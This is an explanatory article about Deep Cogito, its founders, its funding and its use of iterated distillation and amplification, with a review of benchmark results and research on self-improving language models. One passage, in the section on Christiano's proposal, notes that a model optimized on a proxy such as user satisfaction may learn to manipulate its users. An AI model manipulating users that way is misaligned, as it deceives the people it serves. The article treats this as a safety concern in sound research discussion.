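# Drishan Arora and Deep Cogito: the pursuit of superintelligence through iterated distillation and amplification

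## Drishan Arora, Deep Cogito and its aim

Drishan Arora is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Deep Cogito, an AI company in San Francisco. Arora and Dhruv Malhotra, both formerly of Google, started the company in 2024 and announced it in April 2025 with the stated aim of building "general superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human ability across all or nearly all domains. Deep Cogito publishes the Cogito family of language models and trains them by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a loop in which a model uses extra computation to reach better answers and then trains on the results until it can give such answers directly.

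A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers use a score for each attempt to adjust the parameters. During post-training, many recent models also learn to write a reasoning chain, the text they produce while working towards an answer.

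Training a base model from scratch is expensive, but Meta (with its Llama models), Alibaba (with Qwen) and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek have released theirs as open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, even if its makers don't publish the data and training code. Each Cogito model released in 2025 starts from a model in one of these three families. This allowed Deep Cogito, a very small company, to enter the field, but it also makes the company dependent on base models that others release.

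### From Google to the launch

Arora was a senior software engineer at Google. According to VentureBeat's April 2025 coverage of the launch, he says he led the language-model work for Google's generative search product, which writes answers to queries.

Arora then went to South Park Commons, an early-stage investor that runs a fellowship for founders. In a founder profile on its *Deep Cogito* page, he described his current work as "RL alignment techniques for LLMs + information retrieval". RL alignment means using reinforcement learning to make language models behave as their developers intend. Malhotra's profile lists him as a product manager at DeepMind and Google Search and, before or alongside that, a technical lead at Google Search and Microsoft Office. His surname is also Malhotra in press reports from 2025 and a securities filing from April 2026, but it is Malrana in coverage of the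 August 2026 funding round. Malrana may be his current surname, though that coverage doesn't explain the change.

The fullest account of the company's first months comes from Aditya Agarwal of South Park Commons. In *The future of post-training*, Agarwal (2026) explains why his firm invested, so he had reason to tell the story favorably. The two founders joined the fellowship in March 2024 after applying with a plan for a search company. Arora then told Agarwal that they instead wanted to take models that others had trained and released, and align them so much better that Meta's Llama 3 would match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

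About three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 and Google released Gemma 2, which made the plan obsolete. In Agarwal's view, the new models proved Arora's premise that small models could come much closer to large ones than the field assumed, but also ruled out the way he had planned to prove it. Arora retrained on the new base models and kept to his schedule. Deep Cogito's business model leaves it open to the same setback again, because each new open release gives the company a better starting point but may already contain the improvement it was about to offer.

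Agarwal does not mention superintelligence in his account of those months. The target was to match an existing model, and he does not say when superintelligence became the aim. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito releases open-source language models that outperform Llama* (2025), relying on TechCrunch, dates the company's founding to June 2024, so the first plan failed at about the time the company formally began.

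Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $13 million seed round that closed in November 2024, and its partner Eric Vishria joined the board, according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*. Agarwal thought that technique held Arora back less after that than the assumption among investors and engineers that a leading model cost billions of dollars. To answer this assumption, the two men settled on the word "fork", which programmers use when they copy an open project and develop it in a new direction. The word implied that Deep Cogito was continuing to pre-train Llama's base model before any alignment work, rather than only fine-tuning it. Calling the work a fork was partly a pitch, and the company mainly describes post-training in its own posts.

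On 8 April 2025 Deep Cogito came out of stealth with five models, which it said a small team had built in about 75 days.

### The founding argument

Deep Cogito published its reasoning in two posts. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) accompanied the launch, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed on 31 July with a second set of models. Neither post has a byline, so the wording is the company's and not necessarily Arora's.

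Deep Cogito starts its argument with programs that have outplayed the best humans at chess, Go and poker. It attributes their success to two abilities working together. Given more computation, such a program can search further and find a better move. It can then improve itself by training its network on what the search found, so that its next search starts from a better first guess. The company's usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Agarwal reports that Arora describes IDA as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, "applied to natural language".

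Language models already have a looser version of the search in their reasoning chains, since a model that writes for longer before answering often answers better. According to Deep Cogito, they lack the second half of the loop because of how they learn. A small model commonly learns by distillation, which means training it to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower process. Here that process is a larger model, and its ability becomes the small model's ceiling. The largest models learn from data that people have written or selected, so their ceiling is human ability. The company calls the person or model that supplies the training signal the overseer.

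Deep Cogito accepted that better reasoning might bring artificial general intelligence closer, but said that superintelligence requires surpassing the overseer's abilities. In IDA, the training signal comes from the model's own improved answers, so the available computation and how well the loop works should limit the model, rather than the overseer's abilities.

In its July post, Deep Cogito also criticizes other laboratories. It argues that most recent gains came from "searching more", meaning that models wrote longer reasoning chains but got little better at judging which line of reasoning to follow. The company uses "intuition" to mean how well a model answers, or picks a line of reasoning, without long search. It presents improving intuition as its own focus.

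The move from Go to language is doubtful. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from a correct result each time. There is no such rule for judging a legal opinion or a business plan. When a model thinks for longer about one of these, its answer may not improve, and if the answer is worse, training on it reinforces the error. Deep Cogito stated in a footnote that it uses the method in all domains, not only those where answers can be verified, such as coding and mathematics. It did not explain there how it tells better answers from worse ones when they can't be verified.

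The premise about overseers is also too broad. By 2025 developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program could check, and the program does not have to be more capable than the model it checks. Deep Cogito mentioned this technique in July, but its objection was that a signal based only on the final answer leaves the model free to wander before reaching it. The ceiling the company described therefore applies only where no automatic check exists. That still covers a large part of what people want from a language model, so the argument still holds in this narrower form.

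### The two-step plan

Deep Cogito wrote in July 2025 that building superintelligence is "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem". The company planned to develop a "scalable training recipe for unbounded iterative intelligence improvements", then repeatedly apply more computation to it until its models surpassed human performance. Every part of the process, including the methods for supervising the models, would have to keep working on systems smarter than people.

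"Tractable" is a confident word for this. Later in the same post, the company calls improving a model's intelligence, as opposed to letting it search longer, "fundamentally a much harder problem" that needs technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible if "tractable" means only that the remaining obstacles are in machine learning, not in some missing theory of mind. But then we would still know very little about how soon anyone will solve the problem.

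The plan depends mostly on improvement being "unbounded". A recipe that improved a model for three rounds and then levelled off would be useful, but it would not qualify as step one. No finite run of releases can prove that improvement has no limit. Evidence that the gains hold up from one round to the next could still support the plan, provided the base model stays the same, so that the gains don't come from a better starting point.

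In July 2025 the company said it was in step one. It described its models as a proof of concept, not yet trained with the amount of computation usual for post-training, and said the eight models it had made by then had cost under $3.5 million in total, including data and more than a thousand training experiments. It planned to scale up next. VentureBeat reported that Arora called the roadmap "hill climbing", which meant running the models, learning from their reasoning, distilling it into the parameters and repeating.

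### From superintelligence to custom models

Deep Cogito pitched its next release differently. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025), dated 19 November, presents the model as "the best open-weight LLM by a US company" and does not use the words superintelligence or IDA. According to a footnote, the model builds on a DeepSeek base model from a year earlier, so the American contribution is the post-training.

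Deep Cogito's customers became publicly known in 2026. The company earns money from a platform that other companies use to develop their own models from their internal data. Its best-known client is Zscaler, a listed cybersecurity firm. According to Agarwal, Zscaler wanted its own products, measures of success and outcomes trained into the model's parameters, rather than a leading general model with light customisation on top. Arora made the same case in a June 2026 Zscaler press release, saying that defending against the most advanced threats takes "specialized intelligence models, post-trained on a security team's data and outcomes". A specialised model for one security team is far from general superintelligence, but building both may take the same skill.

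Zscaler then became an investor. On 26 August 2026 Deep Cogito announced a $43 million Series A round. TQ Ventures led the round, and Benchmark, Nexus Venture Partners, Atreides Management and South Park Commons also took part. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reports total outside funding of more than $56 million. Much of the new money had probably arrived by the spring. Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc. raised $40.0M*, a record of a US securities filing, shows that on 24 April the company reported raising $39,999,956. Deep Cogito intends to spend the funds on its enterprise business, a larger research team and new open models.

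Descriptions of Deep Cogito changed along with its business. In April 2025, the company described IDA as "a path to general superintelligence" in the subtitle of its launch post. By August 2026, it was labeled a "post-training research lab", and its short description on the South Park Commons page listed large-scale reinforcement learning and recursive self-improvement as its focus. IDA had become one of several research directions, though Agarwal still calls it the core one. SiliconANGLE describes it alongside reinforcement learning with process supervision, which gives a model feedback on the steps of its reasoning as well as on its final answer.

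Deep Cogito kept its old aim but no longer put it in headlines. In June 2026 the company's profile on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, still opened with the sentence "We are building general superintelligence", the wording it had used at the launch.

The reasons given for the work also differ. Agarwal, an investor, argues that base models have become a commodity and that almost every post-trained version of them is "badly under-elicited", meaning that the intelligence is already in the parameters but nobody is getting it out. That is a good case for a post-training company but a weaker one for superintelligence, because a method that draws out what a base model already contains should be limited by that model. The argument in 2025 was that the loop creates ability that no teacher supplied. Both could be true of the same method at different stages, but a strong benchmark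 result does not by itself show which is happening. Arora may not hold Agarwal's view in that form.

By then Deep Cogito also had much better-funded rivals. In January 2026 Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, was describing his pitch for a new start-up as "AI is code, and AI can code", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). The start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million in May at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to one of its lead investors in GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Deep Cogito's total funding is about a twelfth of what Recursive Superintelligence raised in that round and a twentieth of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in its own.

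Socher's company and Deep Cogito mean different things by self-improvement. Socher's company wants AI to rewrite the code that AI systems are built from. In Deep Cogito's loop, the model supplies better answers for its own training, but people still design the procedure, as far as the company has described it. Deep Cogito's aim is smaller and cheaper to try. According to VentureBeat's paraphrase, Arora explained the low cost of the early models by saying that smarter models need better priors, not more tokens. A prior is the model's first guess before it searches.

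That may well explain step one. In the company's plan, step two is to spend more on computation. The Series A raised about twelve times what the first eight models cost. That would pay for a serious attempt at scaling the recipe, if enough is left for training after spending on the enterprise business and new hires.

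## How the training loop works

Deep Cogito took the name and outline of its method from AI safety research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, devised the original scheme to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge. Deep Cogito kept the alternation between amplification and distillation. But a person directs the amplification in Christiano's loop, and Deep Cogito doesn't describe anyone in that role, so its loop needs another way to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

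### Christiano's proposal

Any training method needs a signal that separates good answers from bad. A program can supply it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labeling photographs, but for some tasks neither can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. Human judgments of a plan may be far from the best possible, and it takes about ten years to see how a system performs. For such tasks, developers usually use a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model strongly optimized to raise that number may learn to manipulate its users.

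In iterated distillation and amplification, a person (H) uses copies of the current model (X) as a team of assistants. To answer a question, H asks the copies a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then gives a final answer. H and the copies together are the amplified system. Developers then train X to predict this system's final answers without asking the subquestions.

X starts by answering at random, so H at first answers questions without its help, and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. H can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. H and several copies of X remain slightly more capable than X alone as long as several copies working together do better than one.

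Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, reduces it to a single line. If A(t) is the model after round t, then

A(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(t)))

Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule that rearranges up to 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. This is hard to do in one step when k is large, but it splits easily into two smaller questions: where the item is after half the applications, and where the other half take it from there. On all five problems, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. However, a hand-written algorithm took H's role, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real questions, as Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged.

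The safety argument is inductive and depends on two conditions, which Cotra sets out. Distillation must preserve alignment, so that the faster model behaves as the team would have and picks up no aims of its own. Amplification must also preserve it, so that a team of aligned copies is aligned. If the first model is aligned and both conditions hold in every round, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. If either condition fails in one round, later rounds start from a misaligned model.

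Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly objected to the condition on amplification, arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. For example, a great many people, each working for a single day, could together carry out a procedure that invents an advanced mathematical technique that none of them understands. They could not tell whether the system was using the technique for good or harm, so their good intentions would not ensure that the system was aligned.

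Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on aligned parts to make an aligned whole. In his view, a system goes wrong because some process inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one. He accepted that amplification only works if this is possible, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle how far people can break thinking into parts. His reply makes the condition more precise but doesn't show that it can be met.

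### Deep Cogito's version

In its April 2025 launch post, Deep Cogito describes amplification as subroutines that usually involve more computation. A footnote compares them to writing a reasoning chain, checking an answer and sampling several responses. With M for the model, the loop becomes

M(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(t)))

Deep Cogito's version of the formula omits H, the human. Christiano and his co-authors included a person because, when no external measure of a good answer exists, the objective comes only from how that person chooses the subquestions and combines the replies. People do contribute something to Deep Cogito's training, since the company's cost figure includes "synthetic and human data generation", but it has not said what the human data was for.

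Deep Cogito usually compares its training loop to AlphaGo's. In AlphaGo, a network takes a board position and assigns each move a probability. Monte Carlo tree search uses those probabilities to choose which continuations to try, and returns more often to moves that turn out well. The visit counts are then a better guide to good moves than the network's original probabilities, so the developers retrain the network to predict those counts. This description best fits AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games. Its training reaches an end point when the search no longer changes the network's probabilities in a way the network can learn.

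Thomas Anthony and colleagues described the same pattern in 2017 and called it expert iteration. A slow search acts as the expert, and a fast network learns to imitate it. Christiano and his co-authors said their method was very similar, but the key difference was that it had no external objective, whereas the search in expert iteration optimizes one, such as winning the game.

Yudkowsky explained why that matters with a thought experiment about a network whose Go moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. A second network learns to produce the result of the longer run directly, then runs for longer itself, and so on. If the original network can't keep improving however long it runs, the copies won't either, and the procedure can't reveal this failure without an outside score.

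On mathematics and code, Deep Cogito's loop could be ordinary expert iteration, with an automatic check in place of the rules of Go. On other tasks it has no final score, and the company hasn't described anyone in the role of Christiano's H.

### Intuition and process supervision

For its second set of models, released in July 2025, Deep Cogito concentrated on distillation. It trained three of them, with 70, 109 and 405 billion parameters, mainly to give better answers without writing a reasoning chain. A model with better "intuition" should guess the conclusion its reasoning would have reached without going through the steps. According to a footnote, ordinary distillation from a teacher would not achieve this, because training without the teacher's reasoning chains "is not useful". The company said it took a different approach but did not describe it.

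Deep Cogito trained its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, differently. To improve the model's first guesses both when it answers immediately and when it reasons first, the company also gave it a training signal on the reasoning itself, a method called process supervision. If the signal depends only on the final answer, a reasoning chain that follows five dead ends before reaching the right result is rewarded as much as a direct one. Feedback on the steps can penalize the dead ends. VentureBeat reported that the model runs reasoning chains during training and then trains on its own intermediate thoughts. In a thread on X, Arora credited the models' shorter chains to "a better intuition of the trajectory to take while searching".

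In November, the company again named process supervision as the method behind Cogito v2.1. Judging individual reasoning steps is attractive because checks on final answers let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that checking final answers takes almost no effort, whereas judging steps originally took a great deal of human labor, which much later work tries to automate. A very small company that judges steps at scale has probably automated the job too, in which case the quality of the automatic judge matters a great deal.

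Deep Cogito has not disclosed what that judge is or how many cycles each model went through, and it has not published its training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what the makers of open models release, found no sources for v2.1's post-training data and no peer-reviewed paper. The company's code repository for the second version contains no training code. The number of cycles matters because a single round of sampling answers, selecting some and retraining on them is a standard technique, and the claim that each cycle builds on the last can only be tested with further rounds.

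### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Deep Cogito. Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. During amplification, it answers each question five times independently and chooses the most common answer. If distillation works perfectly, the new model's single answers are exactly as accurate as the old model's majority votes.

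| Questions | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| Model is right 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 19% |
| A test with 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second | 54% | 57% | 63% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favored. The average score on the mixed test still rises, which would look like self-improvement to anyone who saw only the total. But it can never pass 70%, the share of questions on which the model initially favored the right answer. The model also becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

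Even a poor check changes this. Suppose the loop keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, then trains the model on what it kept. Each round doubles the odds that an answer is right, so the model that started with 40% of its answers right reaches 57% after one round and 73% after two. The check only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, including on questions the model gets wrong. It can do this without being able to solve the problem itself.

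### Whether the overseer still sets a limit

Deep Cogito calls its method "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". By the logic of the example, the method can exceed the overseer's ability to find answers but not its ability to recognize them, and research from the past two years mostly supports this.

Self-training usually relies on the hope that models are better at verifying answers than at generating them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, warns that this is not always true. The gap depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both the model that answers and the model that checks. Models also tend to favor their own outputs.

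Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can improve using only its own judgment. They used logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The same model wrote and judged solutions, and the researchers trained it to prefer those it had judged correct. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma started at 31.0% accuracy. Its best result was 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three, so the gains shrank from nearly ten points to less than one. When the researchers used the known answers instead of the model's judgments in the second round, accuracy reached 53.2%.

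The same experiments also produced the result that best supports Deep Cogito's approach. A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, reached 52.8% by criticizing and revising its own solutions over several turns, close to the 53.6% it reached with the known answers. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained less than a point from a single round. Self-judgment may therefore become much more useful as models grow, which would favor the company's move to larger ones. But these scores come from puzzles with one correct solution, and Qi and colleagues found only modest gains, and sometimes losses, on other reasoning tests.

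The gains may shrink partly because the model's answers become too alike. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), self-training raised the chance of getting a correct answer within a few attempts but slightly lowered the chance of getting one within many. The model had converged on particular responses, as the voting model does in the example above.

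#### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks avoids the problem of self-judgment, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new. They usually compare the trained model with its base model over many attempts. If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Training it to succeed every time is very valuable to users, even though the base model could already find the solution.

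*The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that this is mostly what happens. Training improved accuracy on a single attempt, but across the benchmarks, the trained models could no longer solve some questions that the base model sometimes solved, and they gained fewer new ones than they lost. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a simple explanation. If the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce, so the hardest problems teach it nothing. The paper proposes a curriculum, which can take a model past the boundary but has to come from outside the reward.

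The opposing argument is partly about measurement. A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and with many attempts it often will. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure finds that training helps at any number of attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which trained models occasionally found correct solutions that the base model could not.

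The disagreement does limited damage to Deep Cogito's case. If one round of training turns a rare success into a reliable one, the next search can build on it to solve harder problems. The Go programs advanced this way, and Deep Cogito needs the same compounding to occur in language models.

#### What recursive improvement requires

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a theoretical paper, bears directly on the company's use of the word "unbounded". It proves that, in the fully general case, no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Randomizing the check or hiding it from the system that proposes the changes doesn't help. Limiting the number of proposals and the length of each test restores the guarantee, but only for the score being measured. The proof is a limited objection to Deep Cogito, because a check that misses many real improvements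 can still let a system improve for a long time, and engineers rarely need perfection. It does count against any method that promises unlimited improvement without error.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a law that "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." That seems too strong unless the rules of a game count as an import, since AlphaGo Zero learned to beat the best players from little else. If they do count, the law mostly restates the need for a check. Chen and colleagues are more cautious. Across the papers they surveyed, self-improvement was strongest with formal proof checkers, weaker with tests of running code, weaker again with learned judges and weakest with a model's own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and note that nobody has established how little outside information a loop needs to keep improving.

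Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can go beyond its overseers. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. No human teacher could have supplied that answer, but people and programs can check a proof they could not have found.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects progress in fields where answers can be checked to carry over to AI research and lead to superintelligence by 2030. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining obstacles are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* (2026). Experimentation is also a way to check a model's work from outside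 the model. The mathematical results therefore support the general idea behind Deep Cogito's plan, but they are not evidence that its particular recipe works, especially where there is no proof to check.

### Tasks without an answer key

That makes the company's footnote about using the method in all domains its boldest technical claim. For an essay or legal advice, the loop has to rely on people, another model or the model itself to judge the answer. Using people brings back the limit of human ability, and using a stronger model brings back the limit of the teacher's ability, which Deep Cogito set out to escape. A model that judges its own answers has the same blind spots it had when it wrote them. Work by Tan and colleagues, described in the survey, found that rewards based on confidence favor the mistakes a model is surest of.

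A model can also improve in the wrong way without anyone noticing. In one study that Chen and his co-authors cite, nine language models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original. A judge who reads only the translation would probably prefer the smoother version. After several rounds of training on such preferences, the model could write more smoothly without translating more faithfully.

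The problem may be manageable. Model judges agree with people about 80% of the time in one widely used test, and a judge only needs to be right more often than wrong on the answers it judges. Some newer methods break a vague judgment into many small yes-or-no questions that a person can audit. This is close to what Christiano had in mind, since it builds a hard evaluation from easier ones. Deep Cogito may be doing something similar, but it hasn't said so. In its launch post, the company reports that early experiments generalized "to most tasks", but it doesn't separate tasks that have an answer key from tasks that don't. It has mostly published results on benchmarks that have one.

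## The Cogito models and what tests of them show

Deep Cogito released ten language models between April and November 2025. All are hybrid reasoning models, so a user can ask for an immediate answer (standard mode) or have the model write a reasoning chain first (reasoning mode). Most of the published scores come from the company. Outsiders have tested only a few of the models, and some of their results are less favorable than the company's.

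### Cogito v1

The models Deep Cogito released on 8 April 2025 had 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters and were built on Llama and Qwen base models. Deep Cogito compared their standard mode with the versions of Llama and Qwen that Meta and Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, and their reasoning mode mostly with small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its large reasoning model.

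The gains were clearest on MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the 70B model scored 91.7% in standard mode, against 85.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. The 3B and 8B models beat their Llama counterparts by 6.7 and 12.8 points. The 14B and 32B models led their Qwen2.5 counterparts by only two or three points, though that comparison used an average of several benchmarks. Some of the gain over Llama may therefore reflect how much room for improvement Meta's own post-training had left.

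Deep Cogito acknowledged this for tool calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to another program. Its 8B model scored over 89% on every type of call, while Llama 3.1 8B scored between 35% and 54%. Deep Cogito said in a footnote that most of the improvement was because Meta had not properly trained its models for this format, and that the gap was much smaller with ordinary prompts.

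In reasoning mode, the Cogito models scored lower in mathematics than DeepSeek's distilled models of the same size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 70B model scored 83.3% against 89.0%, and the 8B model scored 60.2% against 80.6%. This is awkward for the company's founding argument, which holds that distillation from a larger model puts a ceiling on the smaller one. DeepSeek's models were distilled in this way, so any such ceiling was still well above the Cogito models' scores.

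The company chose not to train for very long reasoning chains, because most users don't want to wait and because short chains are easier to distill in the next round. That choice probably explains much of the deficit.

Deep Cogito removed test questions from its training data by string matching, a search for identical text that misses reworded or translated questions. LiveBench gives better protection because its organizers regularly replace its questions, and the company published a chart of its LiveBench averages. VentureBeat reports an aggregate score, probably that average, of 54.5% for Cogito 70B and 53.3% for Llama 4 Scout, a newer Meta model with 109 billion parameters.

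### An independent test of the first models

Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher of Munich University of Applied Sciences tested 14 models for *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (2025), counting the standard and reasoning modes of Cogito 8B and 70B separately. Each model answered 500 MMLU questions from five subjects twice, first as multiple choice with four options and then in free text. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the free-text answers.

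Cogito 70B in reasoning mode came first in both formats, with 91.0% on multiple choice and 78.8% on free answers. Its combined score was 84.9%, against 78.9% for DeepSeek's distilled 70B model. Its emissions were also 34% lower, at 1,341 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent against 2,042. Dauner and Socher calculated emissions by multiplying measured electricity use by a fixed factor, so the model also used about a third less energy. This is good independent evidence that an early Cogito model was more accurate than its closest rival and used less energy, at least on these subjects. The 8B model in reasoning mode, however, wrote the longest answer in the study, using 37,575 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one algebra question.

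The study also casts doubt on how well the model performs without working through a problem. Deep Cogito reported that the 70B model scored slightly higher on MMLU in standard mode (91.7%) than in reasoning mode (91.0%). In the Munich test, Cogito 70B in standard mode scored at most 80.2% on multiple-choice questions, because that was the third-best score and it belonged to a Qwen model. Dauner and Socher had limited standard-mode answers to a single word. On free-response questions, which had no such limit, standard mode scored 76.4%, close to the 78.8% for reasoning mode.

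The most likely explanation is that the model did some of its reasoning inside its ordinary answers. Two of the five subjects were mathematical, which would also have lowered the scores of a model that had to answer immediately. Either way, the first 70B model's "intuition" was weaker than its standard-mode scores suggest.

### Cogito v2

Deep Cogito released its second set of models on 31 July 2025, with the main goal of improving their intuition. The 70B, 109B and 405B models started from Llama, and the 671B model started from DeepSeek. The 109B and 671B models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. The company had also promised updated versions of its smaller models, but only the 70B size got one.

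Deep Cogito said the 671B model outperformed DeepSeek's original V3 and R1 and matched their updated versions, V3 0324 and R1 0528. It conceded that the model fell short of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, "albeit not by a lot".

Together AI, which hosts the models, reports on its page *Cogito* that the 671B model scored 76.0% in reasoning mode on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 64.7%, Claude 4 Opus 75.8% and o3 81.0%. Deep Cogito nevertheless considered Claude 4 Opus the stronger model, and warned that the newest closed models were better than benchmarks alone might suggest. In standard mode, the 671B model led DeepSeek V3 by 15 points on GPQA Diamond but by less than a point on MATH.

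Whether the Cogito model matched R1 0528 on GPQA Diamond depends on which R1 0528 score is used. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, gives R1 0528 76%, the same as Cogito. DeepSeek's own figure, which SemiAnalysis lists, is 81.0%. Epoch AI also gives the original R1 69%, which would reduce Cogito's lead over it from about eleven points to seven.

The efficiency claim is similarly ambiguous. In its summary, Deep Cogito says the 671B model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than those of R1, and Arora made the same comparison on X. Further down the post, the company names R1 0528 instead. The two versions' chains may differ in length, so the same percentage could describe quite different savings.

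Better intuition should produce shorter reasoning chains at equal accuracy. But a developer can also get these by penalizing length during ordinary reinforcement learning, so shorter chains alone don't establish that intuition improved.

The company spent less than $3.5 million training models in eight sizes, from 3B to 671B. That is very little for post-training on this scale, but it excludes the pretraining of the base models, which Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had paid for. The figure therefore does not show what it would cost to build such a model from scratch. It also cannot include v2.1, which came out nearly four months later.

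Deep Cogito also reported that its models could reason about images, although its own training data contained none. In its example, a model compares a photograph of a duck with one of a lion. The base model could already process images, so the example suggests that reasoning learned on text can carry over to abilities the base model already has. The company did not test the models' visual reasoning on any benchmark.

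### Cogito v2.1

On 19 November 2025, Deep Cogito released a single 671B model, again built on DeepSeek's base. It described its testing more fully this time. It ran each question 32 times on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, eight times on GPQA Diamond, three times on MATH-500 and once on most other tests. Repeats matter most on AIME because one year's contest has only 30 problems, so a single run can easily be off by several points.

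The company tested the model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, using a fixed procedure called Agentless. The model located each fault and wrote one patch, with no tests to check it. The model solved 42.0% of the tasks, according to Together AI's *Cogito v2.1 671B*. This score is not comparable with those from systems that let a model explore the code and try again.

Cogito v2.1's main selling point was brevity. It used an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, the lowest in the company's chart, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 9,178, according to The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model*. Gemini used the most tokens of any model shown, so this comparison is the most favorable to Cogito. The average also pools every benchmark, so a different mix of easy and hard questions would change it.

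Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran its own tests of v2.1. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* republishes the results beside those of an Alibaba model that came out two months earlier and has less than an eighth as many parameters.

| Test | v2.1, as listed by Together AI | v2.1, Artificial Analysis | Qwen3 Next 80B, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
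| GPQA Diamond | 77.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 89.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | 68.8% | 78.4% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | – | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | – | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 46.3% | 60.7% |
| Long-context reasoning | – | 21.7% | 60.3% |

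The outside tests confirm the scores for science and general knowledge, but the model scored 17 points lower in them on AIME, or about five of the 30 problems. The test was repeated 32 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Different prompts or limits on answer length could explain it, but users can't count on getting the higher score. The much smaller Qwen model was also clearly better at contest mathematics, programming problems, following instructions and handling long documents.

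These results also weaken the company's claim to "the best open-weight LLM by a US company". In August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) had given that position to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and noted that it used only half as many tokens as o3 on the firm's tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gives gpt-oss-120b 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 11% for v2.1, and 34% on SciCode, against 41%, though the firm may not have tested the two models under identical conditions. Deep Cogito could reasonably call its model one of the best American open models of the time, but it was not clearly the best.

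### Against the open models of late 2026

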